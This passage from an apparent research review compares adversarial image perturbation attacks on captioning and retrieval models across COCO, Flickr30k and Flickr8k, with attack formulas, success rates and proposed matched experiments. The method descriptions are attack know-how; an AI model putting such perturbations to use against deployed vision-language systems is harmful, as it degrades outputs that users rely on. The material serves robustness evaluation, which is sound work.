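| Chest X-rays | 62.1 | 34.5 | 31.8 |
| Paintings | 66.5 | 47.5 | 44.5 |
| Comics | 67.8 | 51.8 | 50.4 |

All three sources did more damage than random noise, but their effects differed. After subtracting the effect of noise, the X-ray generator did 83% as much damage as the comics generator on VGG-19, but only about a third as much on the other two classifiers. This is compatible with the small source effects in retrieval, because X-rays differ from photographs far more than Flickr30k differs from COCO.

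Part of the transfer may come from the loss. Naseer and colleagues train the generator to change the classifier's scores *relative to* its scores for the clean picture:

$$\max_G\;\text{CE}\big(D(x')-D(x),\,y\big)$$

$D$ gives the classifier's scores, $x'$ is the adversarial image, $y$ is the class and CE is the usual classification loss. In a test with paintings as the source and a photograph classifier as the surrogate, this loss raised attack success by 7 to 9 points over one that used only $D(x')$. The researchers argue that the comparison trains the generator to produce patterns that depend less on the source pictures.

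However, these experiments varied the pictures used to learn the perturbation and didn't sort the attacked photographs by content, so they don't directly test whether some photographs' captions are easier to break.

Faint universal perturbations in captioning don't seem to override most pictures. Under HRA, BLIP's CIDEr on COCO was still 106.6, down from 131.4. If a completely wrong caption scores about 10, the loss would correspond to about a fifth of captions becoming completely wrong while the rest stayed intact:

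$$\pi\approx\frac{131.4-106.6}{131.4-10}=0.20$$

The same loss could also come from minor errors in most captions. If only a fifth of the captions break, the content of the picture may decide which ones. If most captions contain minor errors, the picture still determines most of each caption. Neither case resembles a perturbation that makes the picture irrelevant. CaptionFool's conspicuous patches fit the classification result better, since they forced the attacker's word into almost every caption.

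The easy and hard swaps in CrossVLAD don't contradict this explanation, because CRAFT computes a new perturbation for each picture and can therefore use a cat's resemblance to a dog. A universal perturbation is the same for every picture, so it can't be adapted to what each one shows. Researchers could test the explanation directly by training one universal perturbation with "dog" as its target and comparing its success on cats, buses and chairs. They should also caption the perturbation on a plain grey background. If attacked captions resemble that caption whatever the picture shows, the perturbation has more influence than the picture, but much higher success on cats than on buses and chairs would show that the picture still affects the result.

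### A matched comparison

With the same perturbation from ImageNet, BLIP-2's relative drop was 11 points larger on COCO than on Flickr30k. This difference makes BLIP-2 a good victim model for a matched comparison.

Researchers could apply that perturbation, at its budget of 12/255, to pictures from both datasets after removing any photographs the datasets share. They would count the objects in every picture with the same detector and discard pictures whose captions were false before the attack. They would then pair each Flickr30k picture with a COCO picture that has the same number of objects and nearly the same CIDEr score before the attack. They would compute these scores with five references per picture and one fixed set of word weights. People who don't know which dataset a picture came from would judge whether the attacked caption is true.

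Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only the COCO caption breaks, $c$ the number in which only the Flickr30k caption breaks, and $n$ the number of all pairs. The difference in fragility and its approximate 95% margin are

$$\frac{b-c}{n}\;\pm\;\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With 1,000 pairs, $b=220$ and $c=180$, the difference is 4.0 points with a margin of 3.9, so about a thousand pairs would be just enough to detect a difference of 4 points. The usual Flickr30k test set would be too small after filtering. The perturbation wasn't learned on Flickr30k, so researchers could add the dataset's training pictures, as long as BLIP-2 hadn't trained on them.

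The comparison should start with unmatched pictures, then match them on object count alone, on clean score alone and on both. If the difference in false captions disappears only after matching on object count, the number of objects is a likely cause. If people find no difference in false captions even before matching, the 11-point difference in CIDEr probably came from how CIDEr scores captions.

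If Flickr30k scores are lower on average, matching pictures to COCO's on clean CIDEr will favor Flickr30k pictures whose references happened to suit the victim model's wording. A fall in CIDEr after an attack could then partly reflect the loss of this chance match in wording, which is another reason to have people judge the captions.

Images matched perfectly on these two measures would still differ in subject matter and in how much the victim model had been trained on similar images. Repeating the comparison with a copy of BLIP-2 fine-tuned on Flickr30k would test the effect of that training, and matching images on whether they show people would control for the most obvious difference in subject matter.

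## Whether success on one benchmark predicts success on another

Results on one dataset might predict how much damage an attack will do on another, which of several attacks will do the most damage, or which of several victim models will be most robust. The evidence is strongest for the ranking of attacks, though most of it comes from retrieval. The amount of damage is less reliably predicted, and there is the least evidence on victim models.

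### Six attacks on COCO and Flickr8k

Li and colleagues ran AICAttack and five other methods on both COCO and Flickr8k. AICAttack chooses which pixels to alter by adding up each pixel's attention weights over the whole caption and keeping those with the highest totals. In one example, this selects pixels on a cat, while choosing the top pixels for each word separately also selects pixels around it.

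The attack then looks for harmful colour changes with differential evolution, a search method that builds each new candidate from three old ones:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x_1+\lambda\,(x_2-x_3)$$

Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 and found that the attack reached nearly its full effect within five rounds. The attack on Flickr8k uses nothing learned on COCO, but the experiment can still show whether results on one dataset predict results on the other.

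AICAttack lowered the BLEU-2 score of Show, Attend and Tell by 0.188 on COCO and 0.175 on Flickr8k. For BLIP, the drops were 0.104 and 0.081. COCO therefore looks more fragile with both victims, but the relative drop also depends on the clean scores. It is larger on Flickr8k when

$$\frac{0.175}{c_{\text{8k}}}>\frac{0.188}{c_{\text{COCO}}}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\frac{c_{\text{8k}}}{c_{\text{COCO}}}<0.93$$

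A researcher who knew how far the attacks lowered scores on COCO could have guessed the drops on Flickr8k fairly closely. But the drops alone can't show which dataset is more fragile in relative terms, because that also depends on the clean scores. For BLIP, the relative drop would be larger on Flickr8k only if the clean score there were below 78% of the clean score on COCO.

The COCO drop of 0.188 in BLEU-2, or 18.8 points on a 100-point scale, is 37% of the clean score. In a test of retrained models, Li and colleagues instead list the change for the ordinary Show, Attend and Tell model as −31.6 points, but this appears to be the score left after the attack. The clean score was 50.381, and subtracting 18.8 leaves 31.581. BLEU-1 fits in the same way (71.824 minus 12.7 is 59.124), and BLEU-4 is off by only 0.4.

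### How well the attacks keep their order

Spearman's rank correlation measures whether two lists put the same items in the same order. If $d_i$ is the difference between attack $i$'s ranks on the two datasets and $n$ is the number of attacks, then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and unrelated orders average 0. For the six attacks, ranked by their drop in BLEU-2, the squared rank differences add up to 10 for one victim and 4 for the other, which gives correlations of 0.71 and 0.89.

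One weak attack raises these correlations considerably. The one-pixel attack, which researchers designed to fool image classifiers, did almost no damage and ranked last every time. It therefore adds nothing to the sum of squared differences but increases $n$, which makes the agreement look stronger. Without it, the correlations are 0.5 and 0.8.

AICAttack may have the same effect at the other end of the list. Li and colleagues report that it consistently beat the alternatives. If that means it ranked first on both datasets against both victim models, removing it as well leaves correlations of 0 and 0.6 for the four attacks in between. Either dataset alone would then have been enough to identify the best and worst attacks, but the order of the other four would be much less certain.

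Even the full list has only six attacks. A random ordering of them would match the other dataset at least as well as the observed one 7% of the time for the victim model with a rank correlation of 0.71, and 2% of the time for the one with 0.89. With five attacks, these chances rise to 23% and 7%. At least three of the six attacks are also related, since one runs the same search as another but on randomly chosen pixels, and a third appears to be the version of that search that selects pixels word by word.

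The ranking of attack methods can also change with the model being attacked. In a separate test on COCO, Li and colleagues replaced their search method with others, including two gradient-based ones, the simple FGSM and the more thorough PGD. PGD did more damage than FGSM to Show, Attend and Tell (0.122 against 0.103), but less to BLIP (0.042 against 0.056). The limits on the perturbation also differed between search methods, so these rankings partly reflect those limits.

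### Universal perturbations on COCO and Flickr30k

Huang and colleagues' captioning results allow a comparison between COCO and Flickr30k. They cover eight universal attacks, counting X-Transfer's loss with one surrogate and the three larger versions of X-Transfer separately. Averaged over four victims, the relative drops in CIDEr put the attacks in the same order on both datasets, except that C-PGC and ETU change places. The correlation is

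$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times 2}{8\times 63}=0.98$$

The three larger versions of X-Transfer differ only in how many surrogates they use, so their identical order on both datasets is unsurprising. Without them, the correlation is 0.90. C-PGC and ETU, the only two methods that switch places, are close to tied, with a difference of 2 points on COCO and 0.1 on Flickr30k.

Each attack's average damage was fairly similar on the two datasets in this experiment, differing by no more than about 6 points. The weakest attacks did slightly more damage on Flickr30k and the strongest did less, so no single correction would remove the differences. Results for individual victim models are harder to predict than averages, as the 11-point difference for BLIP-2 shows.

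These perturbations came from the same source for every dataset tested, except C-PGC's, for which the researchers report the best of several versions. AICAttack adapts to each image and to the reference captions used for scoring. That may be one reason its comparison shows less agreement, but the datasets, victim models and metrics also differ.

### Attack rankings in retrieval

Papers on retrieval often report results for the same attacks on both Flickr30k and COCO, which gives many more pairs of rankings to compare. The most common models are ALBEF, TCL and two versions of CLIP, called CLIP-ViT and CLIP-CNN here after their type of image encoder. Using each model as the surrogate and the other three as victims gives 12 combinations in which the attacker has no access to the victim.

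*Transform to Transfer* reports six attacks for all 12 combinations at a budget of 8/255. PGD changes only the picture, while the others also change a word of the text. The table shows how often each attack stopped the victim from finding the right caption, in per cent, with ALBEF as the surrogate:

| Attack | CLIP-ViT, Flickr30k | CLIP-ViT, COCO | TCL, Flickr30k | TCL, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
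| PGD | 10.7 | 21.7 | 24.3 | 34.2 |
| Co-Attack | 29.8 | 50.7 | 39.5 | 57.3 |
| SGA | 36.7 | 63.7 | 87.9 | 87.5 |
| DRA | 46.3 | 69.3 | 91.6 | 88.8 |
| LSSA | 53.3 | 73.0 | 96.2 | 96.0 |
| The paper's own attack | 92.3 | 95.4 | 99.9 | 99.4 |

The order is the same in all four columns. It is also the same on both datasets for each of the 12 combinations, so the rank correlation is always 1.

The success rates themselves are much harder to predict. Against CLIP-ViT, moving from Flickr30k to COCO added 27 points for SGA but only 3 for the strongest attack, which had little room to improve. Comparing odds, the number of successes for each failure, allows for this ceiling. For the first five attacks on CLIP-ViT, the odds on COCO are 2.3 to 3.0 times those on Flickr30k. This pattern does not hold against TCL, where moving to COCO roughly doubles the odds for Co-Attack, leaves them about the same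 for SGA and LSSA, and lowers them for DRA.

The perfect agreement on ranks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ranking also matches the order of publication: PGD (2017), Co-Attack (2022), SGA (2023), DRA (2024), LSSA (2025) and the paper's own method. New attacks often build on older ones and usually have to show an improvement on both datasets, so one could have predicted the ranking from the dates alone.

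*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models*, which introduced LSSA, provides a harder test because it compares attacks of similar strength. It compares PGD, SGA and LSSA with BERT-Attack, which changes only the text, and with Sep-Attack and Co-Attack, which change both the text and the picture. At a budget of 2/255, the rank correlation between Flickr30k and COCO ranges from 0.77 to 1 across the 12 combinations and averages 0.92.

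Almost all of that agreement comes from the ends of the list. PGD is always last, and SGA and LSSA always take the top two places. BERT-Attack, Sep-Attack and Co-Attack lie between them, and among these three the average correlation is only about 0.3. With TCL as the surrogate and CLIP-ViT as the victim, their order on COCO is exactly the reverse of their order on Flickr30k:

| Attack | Flickr30k | COCO |
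|---|---|---|
| Co-Attack | 27.9% | 51.6% |
| BERT-Attack | 29.7% | 51.1% |
| Sep-Attack | 31.3% | 50.7% |

The correlation for all six attacks is still 0.77 in this case. The three attacks are within a point of each other on COCO, so their order there could be due to chance. A ranking from one dataset can separate attacks that differ by tens of points, but a lead of 2 or 3 points may not hold on another.

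The same paper repeats the Flickr30k test with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attack rankings at 2/255 and 8/255 have an average correlation of 0.90 over the 12 combinations, almost the same as the correlation between datasets. Which attack ranks higher therefore depends on the budget about as much as on the dataset.

The largest comparison covers nine attacks. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests a new method, DeBias-Attack, alongside eight older ones. DeBias-Attack tries to remove the part of the gradient that reflects the surrogate model's biases rather than the content of the picture. It estimates that part by also attacking an almost meaningless image, the average of all pictures in the dataset plus a little noise. The rank correlation between the attacks' results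 on Flickr30k and COCO is at least 0.95 for all 12 combinations.

For someone choosing an attack, the correlation matters less than how much performance they lose by choosing on the wrong dataset. In 10 of the 12 combinations, DeBias-Attack was best at stopping the victim model from finding the caption on both datasets, so either dataset would have led to the same choice. In the other two, the attack that won on Flickr30k scored 2.4 and 4.8 points below the best attack when both were used on COCO.

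The larger of these losses may be an error. With ALBEF as the surrogate and TCL as the victim, the main results give DeBias-Attack 97.68% on Flickr30k, while two later tests with the same settings give 91.89%. If the lower figure is right, the GLEAM attack has the highest success rate on both datasets, and all nine attacks rank in the same order on both. The paper's COCO results for Co-Attack with TCL as the surrogate are also suspicious because they are nearly the same as the Flickr30k results. *Transform to Transfer* reports rates 15 to 25 points higher for the same cases.

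Yu and colleagues conclude from the similar pattern on both datasets that their method isn't tied to a particular retrieval benchmark. The results support this for the strongest attacks. However, the three papers are not fully independent evidence. They include several of the same older attacks, and the success rates for PGD and Co-Attack on Flickr30k in *Transform to Transfer* are nearly identical to those in the LSSA paper, so they probably come from the same runs.

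### Predicting captioning damage from retrieval

Retrieval rankings would be more useful here if they also predicted which attacks do the most damage to captions. Yu and colleagues tested five of their nine attacks on COCO captioning, using perturbations made for retrieval. The table compares the fall in CIDEr with the same attacks' success at retrieval on Flickr30k, with ALBEF as the surrogate and CLIP-ViT as the victim:

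| Attack | Finding the caption, Flickr30k | CIDEr, COCO | Relative drop in CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 133.3 | – |
| SGA | 37.1% | 91.2 | 32% |
| DRA | 46.7% | 86.9 | 35% |
| SA-AET | 55.8% | 65.9 | 51% |
| GLEAM | 66.9% | 59.7 | 55% |
| DeBias-Attack | 70.1% | 56.3 | 58% |

The five attacks rank in the same order even though the dataset, task and victim model all changed. A researcher could have picked the strongest of them for COCO captioning without generating any captions. The order differs slightly under METEOR, where DRA falls just behind SGA.

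A larger lead in retrieval success did not always mean a larger lead in captioning. SA-AET beat DRA by 9 points in retrieval and lowered CIDEr by 21 more than DRA did. GLEAM beat SA-AET by 11 points in retrieval but lowered CIDEr by only 6 more than SA-AET did.

The damage varies widely between papers even on one dataset. The LSSA paper also used SGA against captions on COCO, starting from the same clean CIDEr of 133.3, but the score fell only to 116.0, a relative drop of 13% compared with 32% for Yu and colleagues. The perturbation limits probably explain most of the difference, because the LSSA paper's standard limit is 2/255 and Yu and colleagues used 8/255. Both papers tested captioning with the standard metrics on COCO alone, so their results don't show whether the captioning ranking would hold on Flickr30k.

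### Which victim holds up best

Users and developers often care more about how models rank than about how attacks rank. If one captioning model resists attacks better than another on COCO, they would like to assume that it also does so on other datasets.

AICAttack lowered the BLEU-2 score of Show, Attend and Tell more than that of BLIP on both COCO and Flickr8k, even though it could alter twice as many pixels when attacking BLIP. But with only two victim models, their rankings on the two datasets would match half the time by chance.

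The retrieval results in *Transform to Transfer* allow a larger check. They cover six attacks on each of four surrogates, with the other three models as victims, which gives 24 rankings to compare between Flickr30k and COCO. The most vulnerable victim was the same on both datasets in all 24 cases, and the full order was the same in 18. In the remaining six, the other two victims swapped places, and they were less than a point apart on at least one dataset.

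This stability reflects the choice of surrogate more than the robustness of the victims. The most vulnerable victim was always the one most like the surrogate: TCL for ALBEF, ALBEF for TCL, and one version of CLIP for the other. On Flickr30k, SGA perturbations from ALBEF succeeded against TCL in 88% of cases and against CLIP-ViT in 37%. With perturbations from CLIP-CNN, the order reversed, with 18% for TCL and 39% for CLIP-ViT. The same reversal occurred on COCO. These results do not show that either victim is more robust, even though the two datasets agree.

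The definition of success can also reverse a ranking of captioning models. Yu and colleagues asked five multimodal models to describe attacked pictures in at most 50 words, then used CLIP to score how well each description fitted the picture. One measure compares a model's score under attack with that model's own average on clean pictures. The other applies the same thresholds to every model, from 0.20 to 0.40, and averages the success rates. For DeBias-Attack, the results were:

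| Victim | Success by the model's own threshold | Average success by common thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 10.5% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 30.8% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 35.5% |
| Claude 3.5 | 67.7% | 51.0% |

BLIP-2 is the safest model by the first measure and the least safe by the second. The rank correlation between the two measures is −0.4, even though the attacks and victim models are the same. A common threshold penalises a model whose descriptions fit the image poorly before the attack, and a threshold set separately for each model is meant to correct for this.

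The individual thresholds are hard to interpret too. If a threshold were really the average clean score, about half of the clean descriptions would count as failures, so a rate of 10.5% for BLIP-2 under attack suggests that the researchers set it some other way. All five models are also old now, and the results don't show how current ones would rank.

### Models trained to resist attacks

When the attacker has full access to every victim, resemblance to a surrogate no longer affects the ranking. Researchers usually test models hardened against attack this way. They commonly harden a model by adversarial fine-tuning, which trains it further on attacked images to treat them like clean ones. *Robust CLIP* (2024) applies this method to CLIP's image encoder, which many multimodal models use, so one hardened encoder can protect several of them.

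*Sim-CLIP* (2024) describes a later encoder of this kind and compares it with earlier ones on COCO and Flickr30k. At a budget of 8/255, the new encoder raised CIDEr under untargeted attack by up to 7.6 points on COCO and 4.2 on Flickr30k. Targeted attacks at 4/255 succeeded 100% of the time with the ordinary CLIP encoder and 0% with the new one.

Sim-CLIP therefore beat at least one earlier encoder on each dataset. But "up to" gives only the largest gain on each, and the two gains may come from comparisons with different encoders or in different captioning models. They don't show that Sim-CLIP led in every comparison, or how the other encoders ranked. A proper test would compare how several encoders hardened on a third dataset, such as ImageNet, rank on COCO and Flickr30k.

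Such a test would need a measure chosen in advance, because hardened models can differ in how well they caption clean pictures. Suppose one model's CIDEr score falls from 110 to 50 and another's falls from 90 to 48. The first model scores higher under attack, but its relative drop is 55%, compared with 47% for the second. If one paper ranked models by attacked score on COCO and another ranked them by relative drop on Flickr30k, the two rankings could disagree even if each model had the same scores on both datasets.

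Li and colleagues' retraining test shows that a ranking of victim models can easily be wrong, even on one dataset. They trained versions of Show, Attend and Tell on COCO with up to 5,000 adversarial images added. They concluded that adding more of these images made the model harder to attack, because the reported change in BLEU-2 shrank from 31.6 points to 28.7.

If those figures are the scores left after the attack, as the arithmetic for the ordinary model suggests, the conclusion reverses. The clean score stayed at about 50.4, so the attack's damage grew from 18.8 points to

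$$50.433-28.667=21.8$$

The versions with 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 adversarial images fall in between, at 20.0, 20.4 and 20.7. The most heavily retrained model would then be the most vulnerable of the five instead of the most robust. Publishing the clean and attacked captions would show which reading is right.

### Whether the agreement is inflated

Rankings may agree more across these benchmarks than they would elsewhere because the photographs come from Flickr. An attack that exploits something typical of Flickr photographs could do badly on pictures from a phone or a messaging service. Shared training adds to the problem. If every hardened encoder starts from CLIP, for example, they all inherit the same strengths and weaknesses from the web images CLIP was trained on, and their ranking may depend on how well those images match the test images.

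In the retrieval results, the attacks ranked in the same order on both datasets, even though their success rates changed a great deal. For example, SGA's success rate against CLIP-ViT rose from 37% on Flickr30k to 64% on COCO. A gap this large suggests that the two datasets are not effectively the same test.

That reply is weaker than it sounds, because most of the rise probably comes from COCO's longer list of captions. A longer list would raise the success rates and largely preserve the order even if the pictures were exactly the same. The retrieval rankings therefore held on a harder task, but not necessarily under a large change in the pictures. Captioning has no such list, and Huang and colleagues' averages for COCO and Flickr30k are close together, so the ranking there has been tested even less severely.

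The lowest correlations for captioning come from AICAttack's comparison of COCO and Flickr8k, even though both datasets take their images from Flickr. Attacks of similar strength can evidently rank differently on two datasets from the same website.

Only the *Sim-CLIP* experiments include photographs from outside Flickr. Under attack, that encoder also improved answers by up to 6.2% on questions about VizWiz pictures, which were taken by blind people. This suggests that at least part of a hardened model's advantage can carry over to photographs from a different source. But answering a question requires less description than writing a caption, and 6.2% is again a best case.

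Captioning the pictures in VizWiz-Captions, which already has reference captions, would be a stronger test. Researchers could run attacks of similar strength on COCO, Flickr30k and VizWiz-Captions, using the same budget and several victim models, and ask people which captions became false. If the ranking of attacks on COCO matched the ranking on VizWiz-Captions about as well as the one on Flickr30k, shared photographs would no longer be a good explanation for the agreement between COCO and Flickr30k.
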